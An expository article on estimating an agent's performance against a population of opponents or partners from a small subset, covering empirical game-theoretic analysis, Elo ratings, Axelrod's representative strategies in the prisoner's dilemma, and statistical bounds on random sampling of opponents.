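# Estimating an agent's performance against a population from a small subset of opponents or partners

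## What is being estimated, and what an empirical game is

Researchers usually measure how well an agent plays a game by having it play other agents and averaging the results. The average depends on which agents it plays. A poker program can win money from cautious players and lose it to aggressive ones, and a program built to cooperate can work well with one partner and badly with another. When there are dozens or hundreds of possible opponents or partners, testing the agent with all of them is often impractical, so evaluators test it with a few of them and infer the remaining results. Much of the method comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), the practice of building a model of a game from simulated matches and analyzing it with game theory. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces EGTA to around 2000, when researchers were studying programs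 that bid in auctions and set prices.

### The population score

A policy specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise in a game, sometimes with an element of chance. Game theorists usually call this a strategy. A co-player is any other participant, whether opponent or partner, and the population is the full set of co-player policies against which an evaluator wants to know an agent's performance. If every policy plays every other many times, the average results form the payoff matrix A, whose entry A_ij is what policy i earns on average when the co-player uses policy j.

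The members of a population need not matter equally, since an agent may expect to meet some of them every day and others almost never. The target weights w_j, which add up to one, express how much each member j counts. The population score of agent i is its average payoff under those weights:

v_i = Σ_j w_j A_ij

With equal weights this is a plain average, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents as the simplest way to rate a strategy. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) uses the same quantity and calls it "population return". It is an agent's average result against a bot that the evaluator picks uniformly at random before each episode.

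An evaluator who cannot afford the whole sum picks a small set S of co-players, gives each a weight q_j, and computes an estimate from those alone:

v̂_i = Σ_(j in S) q_j Â_ij

The weights q_j need not resemble the w_j, since one member of S may have to represent many policies outside it. The hat on A indicates that each entry is estimated from a finite number of games, so it contains random error, which more games would reduce. But the policies outside S may also behave quite differently toward the agent than those inside it, and more games with the members of S would not reveal this.

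The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a payoff, and the choice can change how an agent is rated. Kaggle Game Arena is a platform where language models play one another at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Game Arena* that the model Grok 4 came third of ten at poker by chips won. Yet it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won most of its chips in a few lopsided victories. An evaluator who counted matches won would have rated it lower.

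### What the full table costs

A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairings, and each pairing needs many games when luck affects the results. The ten models in Game Arena formed 45 pairings. Each pairing played 20,000 hands of poker and 40 games of chess, for totals of 900,000 hands and 1,800 games. To reduce the effect of luck in poker, the organisers had every sequence of deals played twice with the seats swapped. Each model played 180,000 hands, but the confidence intervals of three of the four lowest-placed models still partly overlapped, so the full ranking was not settled.

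The number of hands grows quickly as models are added. An eleventh model would add 200,000 hands, and a hundred models would need 99 million in total. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept to ten models for this reason. They concede that playing a fixed number of games per pair is inefficient, because a one-sided pairing needs far fewer games than one between models of similar strength.

Scoring one newcomer against an existing population takes fewer matches than filling the whole table, because it fills only one row, but that row can still be long. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had AI agents write game-playing programs and tested the programs against archives from a student competition at Tsinghua University, which hold between 44 and 323 programs per game. Each agent could play 128 test matches against opponents of its choosing and request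 16 evaluations against the complete archive. In the game with the largest archive, 128 opponents are about 40% of the archive. The test matches were meant to expose faults in a program, and the official score came only from the complete archive. Evaluators who score a newcomer only against a chosen subset need some reason to believe that the subset is representative.

### A hundred players of rock-paper-scissors

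For example, suppose a population has 100 players, of whom 60 always play rock, 30 always play paper and 10 always play scissors. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a policy's population score is its average over all 100 players, weighted equally. The policy "always paper" beats the 60, draws with the 30 and loses to the 10, so its population score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.5.

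Suppose the evaluator now plays just one opponent of each kind. With equal weights the estimate is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so a policy that does very well in this population looks mediocre. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same three games give exactly +0.5. Three opponents can replace a hundred here because all sixty rock players have the same column in the payoff matrix, so one of them can be given the weight of all sixty. The evaluator has to know that the sixty are alike and how many of them there are, and this knowledge often comes from a payoff matrix that someone has already computed.

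An evaluator without it might draw three players at random. About 73% of such draws contain no scissors player, and in those draws the estimate for "always paper" averages +0.67 because nobody in the sample can beat it. No draw of three can give the correct value of +0.5, because each result is −1, 0 or +1, so the average of three is always a multiple of one third.

Real payoff matrices can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5 mini finished last at poker in Game Arena, far behind the model above it, and lost seven of its nine pairings by wide margins. But it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An evaluator who tested it against only those two models would have judged it a fairly good player.

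### Score, ranking and winner

People who evaluate agents want different things from the exercise, and a subset that serves one purpose may fail another.

Some evaluators want the population score itself, for instance to know how much money a bidding program will make. The natural measure is the absolute error |v̂_i − v_i|, which can be averaged over several agents. Others want to rank several agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kendall-tau distance, the number of pairs of agents that two rankings place in opposite order. Dividing by m(m−1)/2, the number of pairs among m agents, scales it from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the reverse). Others only want to pick the best agent. The same paper defines a top-k identification error, the share of the true best k agents that the estimated top k misses. With k = 1 this is the top-one error, which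 is 0 if the evaluator picked the best agent and 1 otherwise.

In the rock-paper-scissors population, "always paper" scores +0.5, "always rock" −0.2 and "always scissors" −0.3. A method that overstates all three scores by 0.4 has a large absolute error but still gets the ranking and the winner right. Suppose another method returns +0.5, −0.26 and −0.25. No score is off by more than 0.06, but the method ranks scissors above rock. This reverses one of the three pairs, so the normalised Kendall-tau distance is one third.

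Picking the winner is often the easiest of these tasks. When the three policies face the same three randomly drawn opponents, "always paper" has the highest score in 54% of draws and ties for the highest in another 38%, even though its estimated score is wrong every time. Another policy leads in the remaining 8%. This tolerance for error depends on the winner's large lead and would disappear if the two best policies were close.

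When an evaluator picks the agent with the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate is on average too high, because the highest is likely to be one raised by luck. An evaluator who also wants an unbiased estimate of the chosen agent's performance should score it on new games played after the choice.

These errors can't be detected without the true scores, so careful researchers check their subset on a held-out policy, one not used to choose the subset. Builders of ordinary benchmarks face the same problem with tasks in place of opponents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the researchers wanted a smaller set of tasks that would keep each agent's score close to its full-benchmark score and preserve the ranking of the agents. They chose tasks using the results of all agents but one, compared the remaining agent's score on the subset with its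 score on the full benchmark, and repeated this for each agent. The check matters because two opponents that seem interchangeable for every agent tested so far may produce different scores for a new kind of agent.

### Elo ratings and cycles

There is an old way to avoid filling in the table, which is to assume that skill is a single number. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player i a rating θ_i and predicts the probability that i beats j from the difference between their ratings:

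p̂_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400))

Two players with equal ratings have equal chances of winning, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 76% of the time. Because n ratings replace n(n−1)/2 pairwise win rates, they can be used to predict results between players who have never met, and a newcomer needs only enough games to estimate one rating.

The saving depends on the assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will beat C by even more. This fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a cycle that game theorists call intransitivity. An evaluator who sees paper beat rock and rock beat scissors, and then fits Elo ratings, will wrongly predict with great confidence that paper beats scissors. If the data include all three pairings, the ratings come out equal, and Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*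 that Elo then predicts even chances in games whose outcome is certain.

Cycles also occur in serious games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives the video game StarCraft II as an example, and Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy version almost always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others favoured the policy version over the value version, even though the policy version lost most of their games.

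Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that when Elo ratings are fitted to a complete table in which every pair counts equally, each player's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. This softens the criticism, because Elo can misjudge individual pairings and still get every player's average win rate right. The averages can be wrong when the table is incomplete, as it is with a small subset of opponents, because Elo's predictions then have to fill the gaps. Still, Lanctot and colleagues found that Elo consistently reduced ranking error when they compared ways of ranking agents from few samples, using synthetic data and the scores of programs that play Atari video games.

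### Building an empirical game

EGTA estimates the payoffs for a limited set of strategies and treats the resulting table as a game. It does not require skill to be a single number.

The analyst begins by choosing a set of strategies, nearly always a tiny fraction of those available to the players. These may be heuristics from domain experts, competition entries, or trained neural networks. A simulator then plays out profiles, where a profile assigns a strategy to each player. With two interchangeable players and k strategies there are k(k+1)/2 distinct profiles, including those in which both players use the same strategy, and the number grows much faster with more players. The analyst averages the results for each profile to estimate its payoffs, and the table of these estimates is the empirical game. In Wellman and colleagues' worked example of a small auction, each average covers 10,000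 simulations.

Next the analyst solves it. A best response is a policy that earns the most against given co-players. A Nash equilibrium is a profile, possibly with players choosing at random among several strategies, in which everybody is already playing a best response, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Regret measures how far a profile falls short of this. For player i it is the most that the player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

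regret_i = max over s′ of u_i(s′, others) − u_i(current strategy, others)

Here u_i is the payoff to player i, and an equilibrium is a profile in which every player's regret is zero. Checking one profile without random choices requires only its own payoffs and those of the profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy. With two players and ten strategies each, that means 19 profiles out of 100. An incomplete payoff table is therefore often enough for EGTA.

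Finally, the analyst looks for strategies to add, typically ones that do well against the current solution, and repeats the process. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this step matters. Suppose the game initially includes only rock and paper. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so at equilibrium both players play paper and neither has any regret. Once scissors is added, a player who switches from paper to scissors gains a point, so the profile in which both play paper now has a regret of 1. Solving the larger game gives a new equilibrium in which both players choose each move with probability one third. Regret in an empirical game is always relative to the strategies included, so it may be low only because nobody has yet simulated the strategy that would raise it.

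### Which opponents should count

EGTA contributes two things to the estimation of population scores. The first is the payoff matrix, along with techniques for deciding which of its entries are worth simulating. The second is the option of weighting opponents by how often they appear in an equilibrium instead of weighting them equally.

The argument against equal weights is that a population's makeup often depends on who happened to submit what. In a population with one player each of rock, paper and scissors, every policy scores 0 under equal weights. If somebody enters a second copy of scissors, "always rock" rises to +0.25 and "always paper" falls to −0.25, although no player has become better or worse. Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar example to argue for equilibrium weights, a method they call Nash averaging. With these weights, the two copies of scissors share the weight of the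 original and every score stays at 0. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add that an obviously flawed opponent should count for little, because an agent is less likely to meet one in practice. They favour NE-regret, which is a strategy's regret when everyone else plays the equilibrium.

The two kinds of weighting can rank strategies very differently. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) had ten types of pricing strategy compete in simulated markets with two sellers. They call the equal-weight average a naive belief about who the opponent will be. In the market where both sellers had the lower of two cost levels, the type with the third-highest average had the largest NE-regret, while the type with the ninth-highest had an NE-regret of zero.

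Equilibrium weights also have a drawback, because they ignore how common each strategy is in the population. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors gives each move a weight of one third, and "always paper" scores 0 under those weights. Against the actual population of 60 rock, 30 paper and 10 scissors players, it scores +0.5. More simulation won't close this gap, because the two scores measure different things. If the agent will meet those hundred players, equilibrium weights discard the useful fact that sixty of them play rock. If the players can notice that paper is winning and switch to scissors, the +0.5 won't last, and performance against the equilibrium is the safer guide. Li and Wellman allow for the first case in a footnote, where they recommend measuring regret against a solution that includes particular flaws when there is some basis for expecting opponents to have them.

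## Axelrod's five representative strategies

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod had a complete payoff matrix for 63 strategies in a simple game, but it was too detailed for him to see why some did better than others. He found that a strategy's results against five of the 63 predicted its average against all of them quite closely. The strategies' code survives, so other researchers have rerun the tournament, checked the prediction and seen what happens when different strategies enter.

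### The second tournament

The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. On each move, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more on a single move, but the players meet many times, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier.

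Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, had won an earlier tournament with 14 entries. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported on a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first. A program that chose its moves at random brought the field to 63. Each strategy played five games against every member of the field, including a copy of itself, and the games averaged 151 moves. A strategy's score was its average number of points per game, which is a population score with equal weights. In a game of that length, two strategies that always cooperate with each other earn 453 points each, and two that always defect earn 151. Tit for Tat won again with 434.7 points, or 2.88 per move.

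### The equation

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that he chose the five opponents by stepwise regression. This procedure builds an equation by adding or removing one predictor at a time, according to how much each improves the fit. Here the candidate predictors were the scores against individual opponents. In points per move, the result was:

v̂ = 0.795 + 0.202 s₆ + 0.198 s₃₀ + 0.110 s₃₅ + 0.072 s₄₆ + 0.086 s₂₇

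Here s₆ is a strategy's average score per move against the entry that finished sixth, and the other subscripts also give finishing places. For a strategy that earns 3 points a move against all five, the equation predicts an average of 0.795 + 3 × 0.668 = 2.80 against the whole field. If the strategy earned only 2 points a move against the entries that finished 27th and 46th, the prediction would fall to 2.64.

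The coefficients add up to 0.668. The constant accounts for the remaining third of the field, as though every strategy earned about 2.39 points a move against it. An opponent that represented only itself would have a coefficient of 1/63, or 0.016. The sixth-placed entry has nearly 13 times that, so it represents about 13 strategies. By the same measure, the five together represent about 42 of the 63. Axelrod calls the group behind each representative its constituency.

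The representatives were not especially strong players. Three are "nice", Axelrod's word for strategies that never defect first. One of these, Revised State Transition, estimates how the other player responds to each combination of moves and then plays whatever should score highest in the long run. Its program contained an error, but it was still a useful test of other strategies. The other two representatives look for players they can exploit. Tester, which came 46th, defects on the first move. If the other player ever retaliates, Tester responds by cooperating and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it soon starts defecting on every other move. Tranquilizer, which came 27th, establishes a period of cooperation before it defects, and it defects more often if the other player tolerates it.

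### Checking the fit

Axelrod's predicted and actual scores have a correlation of 0.979. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.96, which is the share of the variance in scores that the equation accounts for. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.979 as Axelrod's R², so its own R² of 0.957 looks like a small decline, although the two R² values are almost identical.

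To get that result, they took the strategies' original Fortran code from a University of Michigan web page and changed little more than modern compilers required. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's five game lengths and fitted a new equation using the same five opponents.

| Opponent | Place in 1980 | Axelrod | Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 6 | 6th | 0.202 | 0.232 |
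| Revised State Transition | 30th | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| Rule 35 | 35th | 0.110 | 0.072 |
| Tester | 46th | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| Tranquilizer | 27th | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Constant | | 0.795 | 0.791 |

Two of the coefficients changed by about a third, but the new equation, like the old one, predicts 2.80 for a strategy that earns 3 points a move against all five. The predictions are more reliable than the individual coefficients. Strategies that do well against one cooperative opponent tend to do well against another, so a regression can shift weight between the two opponents without changing its predictions much.

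Knight and colleagues also tested how many opponents the equation needs, using backward elimination, which removes the least useful predictors one at a time. The largest gain in R² came when the equation had five predictors, and adding more helped little. Five was therefore a sensible number, although Axelrod later used eight, which raised the share of variance explained to 98%.

A strategy's scores against the five opponents are part of the average they are supposed to predict, but they make up only 8% of it, and the coefficients are far larger than this overlap would produce. A more serious problem is that Axelrod used the same 63 strategies to choose the opponents, fit the coefficients and measure the fit. There are about seven million ways to choose five opponents from 63, and a procedure that searches among them will partly fit chance patterns among these entrants. The 25,000 reruns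 show that the equation did not depend on the particular random moves in Axelrod's tournament, but they involve the same entrants. A proper test would need held-out policies, which researchers later used in the racing game Gran Turismo.

### Why the equation picks the wrong winner

The equation does not identify the winner, Tit for Tat, even among the strategies it was fitted to. Axelrod's table of errors implies predicted scores of 421.4 points per game for Tit for Tat, 422.0 for the entry that finished 18th and 423.3 for the one that finished 16th. An evaluator who had only the five results would have chosen the 16th-placed entry.

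This is compatible with an R² of 0.96 because the field included some very poor strategies. Scores ran from 220 to 435, but 52 of the 63 were above 380. Much of the variance the equation explains is between those 52 and the other 11. Among the 52 alone, its predictions account for only about 62% of the variance. The average error across the whole field is 7.7 points per game, while only 3 points separated first place from third.

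The equation also does little to separate nice strategies. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, and nice strategies never stop cooperating with each other, so all 39 earned 453 points per game from each of the three nice representatives. Their predicted scores could differ only because of their results against Tester and Tranquilizer, whose coefficients add up to just 0.158. For example, the entry that finished 28th matched Tit for Tat against the three nice representatives, and scored 3 points less against Tester and 1.4 less against Tranquilizer. The equation's predictions for the two are within half a point of each other, but their scores against the whole field were 31 points apart.

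So playing only the five opponents would have been enough to separate poor strategies from decent ones, but not to rank the leaders. It would have taken less than a tenth as many games as playing everybody.

### Changing the weights

Axelrod used the representatives mainly to ask whether Tit for Tat would still have won in a different field. He imagined that one constituency was five times as large as it really was and computed each strategy's new score as

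T′ = T + 4cs

where T is the original score, c is the representative's coefficient and s is the strategy's score against that representative. The original score already counts the constituency once, so the formula adds it four more times. In the terms used earlier, he was changing the target weights without playing any new games. He did this for each of the five representatives, and a sixth time for the residuals, the part of each score that the equation does not explain.

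Tit for Tat came first in five of the six hypothetical tournaments. The exception was the tournament that enlarged the constituency of Revised State Transition. A strategy by Robert Leyland, which had finished 49th with 385.0 points, earned 90 points per game more than Tit for Tat against Revised State Transition. Multiplying this by 4 × 0.198 gives an advantage of 71 points, which exceeds the original gap of 50.

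Axelrod concluded that Tit for Tat's victory was "very robust indeed". The exercise shows that the result holds under large changes in the proportions of the 1980 field. But it can only change the influence of strategies already entered, so it doesn't test how Tit for Tat would do in a field with new kinds of strategy.

### Evolving strategies against the representatives

Axelrod (1987) later used representatives to save computing time in *Evolving New Strategies*, which searched for strategies with a genetic algorithm. This method keeps the better candidates in each generation, recombines them and makes occasional random changes. Each candidate was a string of 70 letters. Of these, 64 specified whether to cooperate or defect after each possible history of the last three moves, and six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are about 10²¹ such strings.

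Each generation had 20 candidates, and each candidate played 151 moves against each of eight representatives, for about 24,000 moves in all. Playing all 63 strategies would have taken about 190,000. Each of the 40 runs lasted 50 generations, so the reduction was considerable for the computers of the time. Each candidate's score was a weighted average, with weights chosen to reflect the whole field.

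Most runs produced strategies much like Tit for Tat. In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy had a weighted score of at least 450, substantially better than Tit for Tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to identify the opponent. They then exploited one of the eight representatives but achieved somewhat less cooperation with two others.

Axelrod thought that these strategies were "probably not very robust in other environments". The weights are one reason to doubt their robustness. A representative's large weight is justified as long as strategies that do well against it also do well against its constituency. A strategy that exploits a weakness peculiar to the representative gets credit for beating the whole constituency, although most of its members may not share that weakness. The eight opponents had summarised the original entries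 very well, but the search rewarded candidates for differing from those entries in a way that scores against the eight could not reveal. Anyone who trains an agent against a small set of opponents runs the same risk, and should evaluate it against others.

### How much depends on who entered

Choosing a good subset helps only if the population is the right one. Axelrod's first tournament shows how much a single entrant can matter. Its eight nice strategies earned about 600 points per game from each other, so their order depended on the other seven entries. Axelrod found that two of these, which he called kingmakers, largely decided it. The more important was Downing, which came tenth. Tit for Tat earned 597 points from Downing, while Rudy Nydegger's third-placed entry earned 158. Without Downing, averaging the remaining results in Axelrod's table puts Nydegger's strategy first with 509 points,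 Tit for Tat second with 498, and the original runner-up sixth.

A strategy that does well against one set of entrants may also do poorly against another. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have easily won the first tournament if anybody had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where strategies like Tester exploited its tolerance of single defections, and it came 24th.

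Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament by dividing the 15 strategies into three groups of five and having the group winners play a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time, behind two other strategies with 30% and 25%. These win rates exaggerate the differences between the strategies, because the finalists were usually nice strategies that cooperated with each other almost always, so a point or two could decide the final. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice strategies, Tit for Tat tied for last place, but the best and worst totals differed by only about 5 points in 4,790.

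In the reproduction of the second tournament, Tit for Tat came first in 63% of the 25,000 reruns, and a strategy by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won 31%. The reruns differed only in the random moves that some strategies make. Axelrod ran his tournament once, so there was roughly a one in three chance that the same 63 strategies would have given him a different winner. Danny Champion's strategy, second in 1980, came 12th on average in the reruns. Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code but could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

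They next added one to four newcomers to the field, trying every possible combination of 209 further strategies from a modern software library. Tit for Tat won 85% of the fields with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. The 85% is not comparable with the 63% from the reruns, although Knight and colleagues describe it as an increase in Tit for Tat's chance of winning. The 63% is a share of single tournaments, each affected by luck, while the 85% is a share of different fields, with results averaged over 250 repetitions to remove most of the luck. With one newcomer, Tit for Tat won 177 of the 209 fields, and other strategies from the original tournament won the remaining 32. A single newcomer could therefore stop Tit for Tat from winning without coming first itself.

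The four added strategies make up only 6% of the 67 entrants. Larger additions changed the results more. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, Tit for Tat fell to fourth, and a more generous variant of it won. When they combined all 209 library strategies with the original 63, Tit for Tat came 57th out of 272. Borufsen's strategy ranked highest among the original entries, in 16th place.

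Computer-trained strategies took eleven of the top 15 places in that tournament. Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had trained strategies of this kind against more than 170 opponents using the same library. The eleven had probably been trained against much of the field, so their success is less surprising and doesn't assure that they would do as well against unfamiliar opponents.

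Axelrod's equation cannot account for changes in the field. Tit for Tat scores the same against the five representatives whatever other strategies enter, so the equation predicts 2.79 points a move for it whether it finishes first or 57th. Predicting scores in a new field requires at least new coefficients, and perhaps new representatives. In a 2025 blog post about the reproduction, Vincent Knight writes that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake" and argues that Tit for Tat's many wins in slightly enlarged fields show how well the original field suited it.

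A strategy's ranking depends on the rules of the game as well as on the other entrants. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with the original entrants and a 1% chance that any move would be flipped. Tit for Tat does badly with such errors, because after one mistaken defection two copies of it take turns retaliating until another error interrupts them. It fell to 28th place, and the winner was a strategy that had come 47th in 1980. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, who would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them. Axelrod had earlier rerun the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, and Tit for Tat still won.

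## Random samples of opponents in the prisoner's dilemma and Othello

Axelrod could pick five representatives because he already had results against all 63 strategies. An evaluator without a complete payoff matrix can draw opponents at random instead. This usually takes hundreds of opponents rather than five, but in any game, probability theory gives a bound on how far the sample average is likely to be from the population score.

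### How many random opponents are enough

Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008) worked out such a guarantee in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*. Co-evolutionary learning resembles the genetic algorithm that Axelrod used, except that the candidate strategies play one another instead of fixed representatives. A strategy's score against the other candidates is a poor measure of its quality, because those candidates keep changing. They therefore defined a strategy's generalisation performance as its average result against all strategies in the game, and proposed to estimate this population score from N strategies drawn at random.

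Their test case was a prisoner's dilemma with several levels of cooperation, from full cooperation to full defection. They considered only deterministic strategies that choose each move from the two players' previous moves. With c levels, such a strategy needs an opening move and a response to each of c² situations, so there are c^(c²+1) strategies, or 32 with two levels, 59,049 with three and about 17 billion with four.

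To derive the bound, let σ² be the variance of an agent's results across the population. The estimate's error is the average of N differences, each between a randomly drawn result and the population score v, and each difference is zero on average. Since the draws are independent, the cross terms in the squared error average to zero, so the expected squared error is σ²/N. If the error is at least ε with probability p, the expected squared error is at least pε². So p is at most σ²/(Nε²), which is Chebyshev's inequality.

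The evaluator does not know σ², but the rules of the game usually fix the lowest and highest possible results. If these are a distance R apart, the variance is at most R²/4, which happens when half the results lie at each extreme. This gives

P(|v̂ − v| ≥ ε) ≤ R²/(4Nε²)

For a given number of random draws, the sampling error depends only on the spread of the results, whether the population has 59,049 strategies or 17 billion. If the evaluator never draws the same opponent twice, a small population reduces the error, which falls to zero when the sample includes every opponent.

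Suppose the evaluator wants an estimate within 5% of the payoff range. With 500 opponents, the bound on the probability of a larger error is 1/(4 × 500 × 0.05²) = 0.20. With 2,000 it is 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality is pessimistic here, because it uses only the variance of the results. Hoeffding's inequality also uses the fact that each result lies within a fixed range:

P(|v̂ − v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/R²)

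It requires only 738 opponents for the same precision and the same 0.05.

The difference between the two inequalities grows when the evaluator scores many agents on one sample. To be 95% sure that the estimates for 100 agents are all within 5%, the evaluator can limit each agent's failure probability to 0.0005. Chebyshev's inequality then requires 200,000 opponents and Hoeffding's requires 1,659. With either inequality, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of opponents required.

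### The observed errors

In the game with three levels of cooperation, a computer could play every strategy against every other, so Chong and colleagues could compare estimates with true scores. They picked 4,000 strategies at random and estimated each one's score from samples of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 opponents, using 50 samples of each size. They scored strategies both by average payoff per move and by the share of matches won. A win meant earning more than the opponent, and a draw counted as a loss.

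The choice between these measures changes which strategies look good. Nobody can outscore a player who always defects, so always defecting has the highest possible win rate. Tit for Tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, never earns more than its opponent in a match, so its win rate would be zero.

On both measures, large errors were rarer than Chebyshev's bound allows. Relative to the range of possible results, estimates of average payoff were usually more accurate than estimates of win rate, because payoffs varied less. Chong and colleagues list the true variances for ten strategies. The variances of payoffs were between 14% and 34% of the theoretical maximum, while those of win rates were between 52% and almost 100%, with five of the ten within 3% of the maximum. A win-or-lose result always lies at one end of its range, so a strategy that wins about half its matches has nearly the maximum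 variance, which is the worst case the bound allows for.

A very small sample can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is. One of the ten strategies had the same outcome against all ten opponents in a sample, so its estimated variance was zero and its score looked exact. Its true variance implies that it either won about 85% of its matches or lost about 85% of them. For such a strategy, about one in five samples of ten opponents would show no variation.

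With four levels of cooperation, there were too many strategies to compute true scores, so Chong and colleagues used scores against a sample of 100,000 opponents as the standard. They measured the errors of smaller samples for the best strategies from 30 runs of co-evolutionary learning. The last column of the table gives Chebyshev's bound on the error at a failure probability of 2.5%.

| Random opponents | Average error in win rate (percentage points) | Average error in payoff (scale of 0 to 5) | Chebyshev limit for win rate (percentage points) |
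|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.51 | 0.040 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.009 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 1.4 |

Chong and colleagues give limits of 20, 4.5 and 2 points, but these correspond to a failure probability of 1.25%, not the 2.5% they state. The comparison also makes the estimates look somewhat better than they are, because an average error is smaller than a limit that errors should rarely exceed. With 500 opponents and the largest possible variance, ordinary sampling theory predicts an average error of about 1.8 points, so the observed 1.5 is in line with theory and the bound was loose.

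### Fewer opponents, and a test in Othello

Chong, Tiño and colleagues (2012) tightened the analysis in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*. They used the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. To be 95% sure of an error below δ, the evaluator needs (1.96σ/δ)² opponents, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. For an error of 5% of the range, this is at most 385. They used the Berry–Esseen theorem to check how close the averages come to a normal distribution for a given sample size. They settled on 2,000 opponents for the three-level prisoner's dilemma and 5,000 for Othello. These numbers reflect diminishing returns rather than a threshold: with 2,000 opponents, the margin of error for a win rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, and halving it would take 8,000.

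They also examined how many opponents it takes to tell which of two strategies is better. Both strategies play the same opponents, and the evaluator analyses the difference in their results against each one, so an unusually hard or easy sample tends to affect both alike. In their example, the true win rates were 42% and 31%. With 50 opponents, only four of ten samples showed a statistically significant advantage for the better strategy, and in three the worse strategy came out ahead. With 400 opponents, all ten samples showed a significant advantage for the better strategy. Even a gap of 11 points can therefore take several hundred random opponents to establish reliably.

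In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over the opponent's discs that they enclose. Each strategy in the experiment consisted of 64 weights, one per square, used to evaluate the board after each legal move. The weights could be any numbers between −10 and 10, so there were infinitely many possible strategies, but the sampling theory still applies.

Chong and colleagues changed the learning procedure so that in each generation, all 50 strategies played newly drawn random opponents instead of one another. Those with the best averages survived. After 200 generations, the researchers scored the winners against a separate sample of 50,000 opponents. For strategies playing black, the old procedure produced an average win rate of 74.5%. The new one produced 82.2% with 50 opponents per generation, 87.5% with 500, 89.9% with 5,000 and 90.6% with 50,000. Results for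 white were similar.

Using 50 random opponents improved results without requiring more games than the old procedure. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 opponents required ten times as many games and improved results by 0.7 points. With 50 opponents, the margin of error for a single strategy is up to 14 points, which is too large for a careful evaluation. Samples of 50 were still useful for training, probably because each generation had a new sample, so a strategy that survived one generation by luck had to do well against different opponents in the next.

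### More opponents or more games

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a second match between the same two strategies would have repeated the first exactly. When chance affects results, the evaluator has to choose between playing new opponents and playing the same ones again. Survey statisticians face the same choice in two-stage sampling, such as when they sample schools and then pupils within each school. Knottnerus (2011) derives the standard formulas in *Simple derivations of variance formulas in two-stage simple random sampling*.

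Suppose a population has n opponents with equal weights. The evaluator draws m of them at random, without repeats, and plays k games against each. The error of the resulting average has two parts:

- The true average against the m chosen opponents differs from the average against all n. If S² is the variance between opponents, this part has variance (1 − m/n)S²/m. The factor in brackets falls to zero when the sample includes everybody.
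- The average of k games against an opponent differs from the true average against that opponent. If s² is the average variance of a single game within a pairing, this part has variance s²/(mk), because there are mk games in all.

Luck within games is zero on average whichever opponents the evaluator draws, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

Var(v̂) = (1 − m/n)S²/m + s²/(mk)

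Suppose the population has 100 opponents, the variance between opponents' mean scores is S² = 0.09, the variance between games against the same opponent is s² = 0.16, and the agent can play 1,000 games in total. If it plays 100 games against each of ten randomly chosen opponents, the choice of opponents adds 0.9 × 0.09/10 = 0.0081 to the variance of the estimate, and the variation between games adds 0.16/1,000 = 0.00016. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.091. If it plays ten games against each of the 100 opponents, only the variation between games remains, and the standard error is 0.013.

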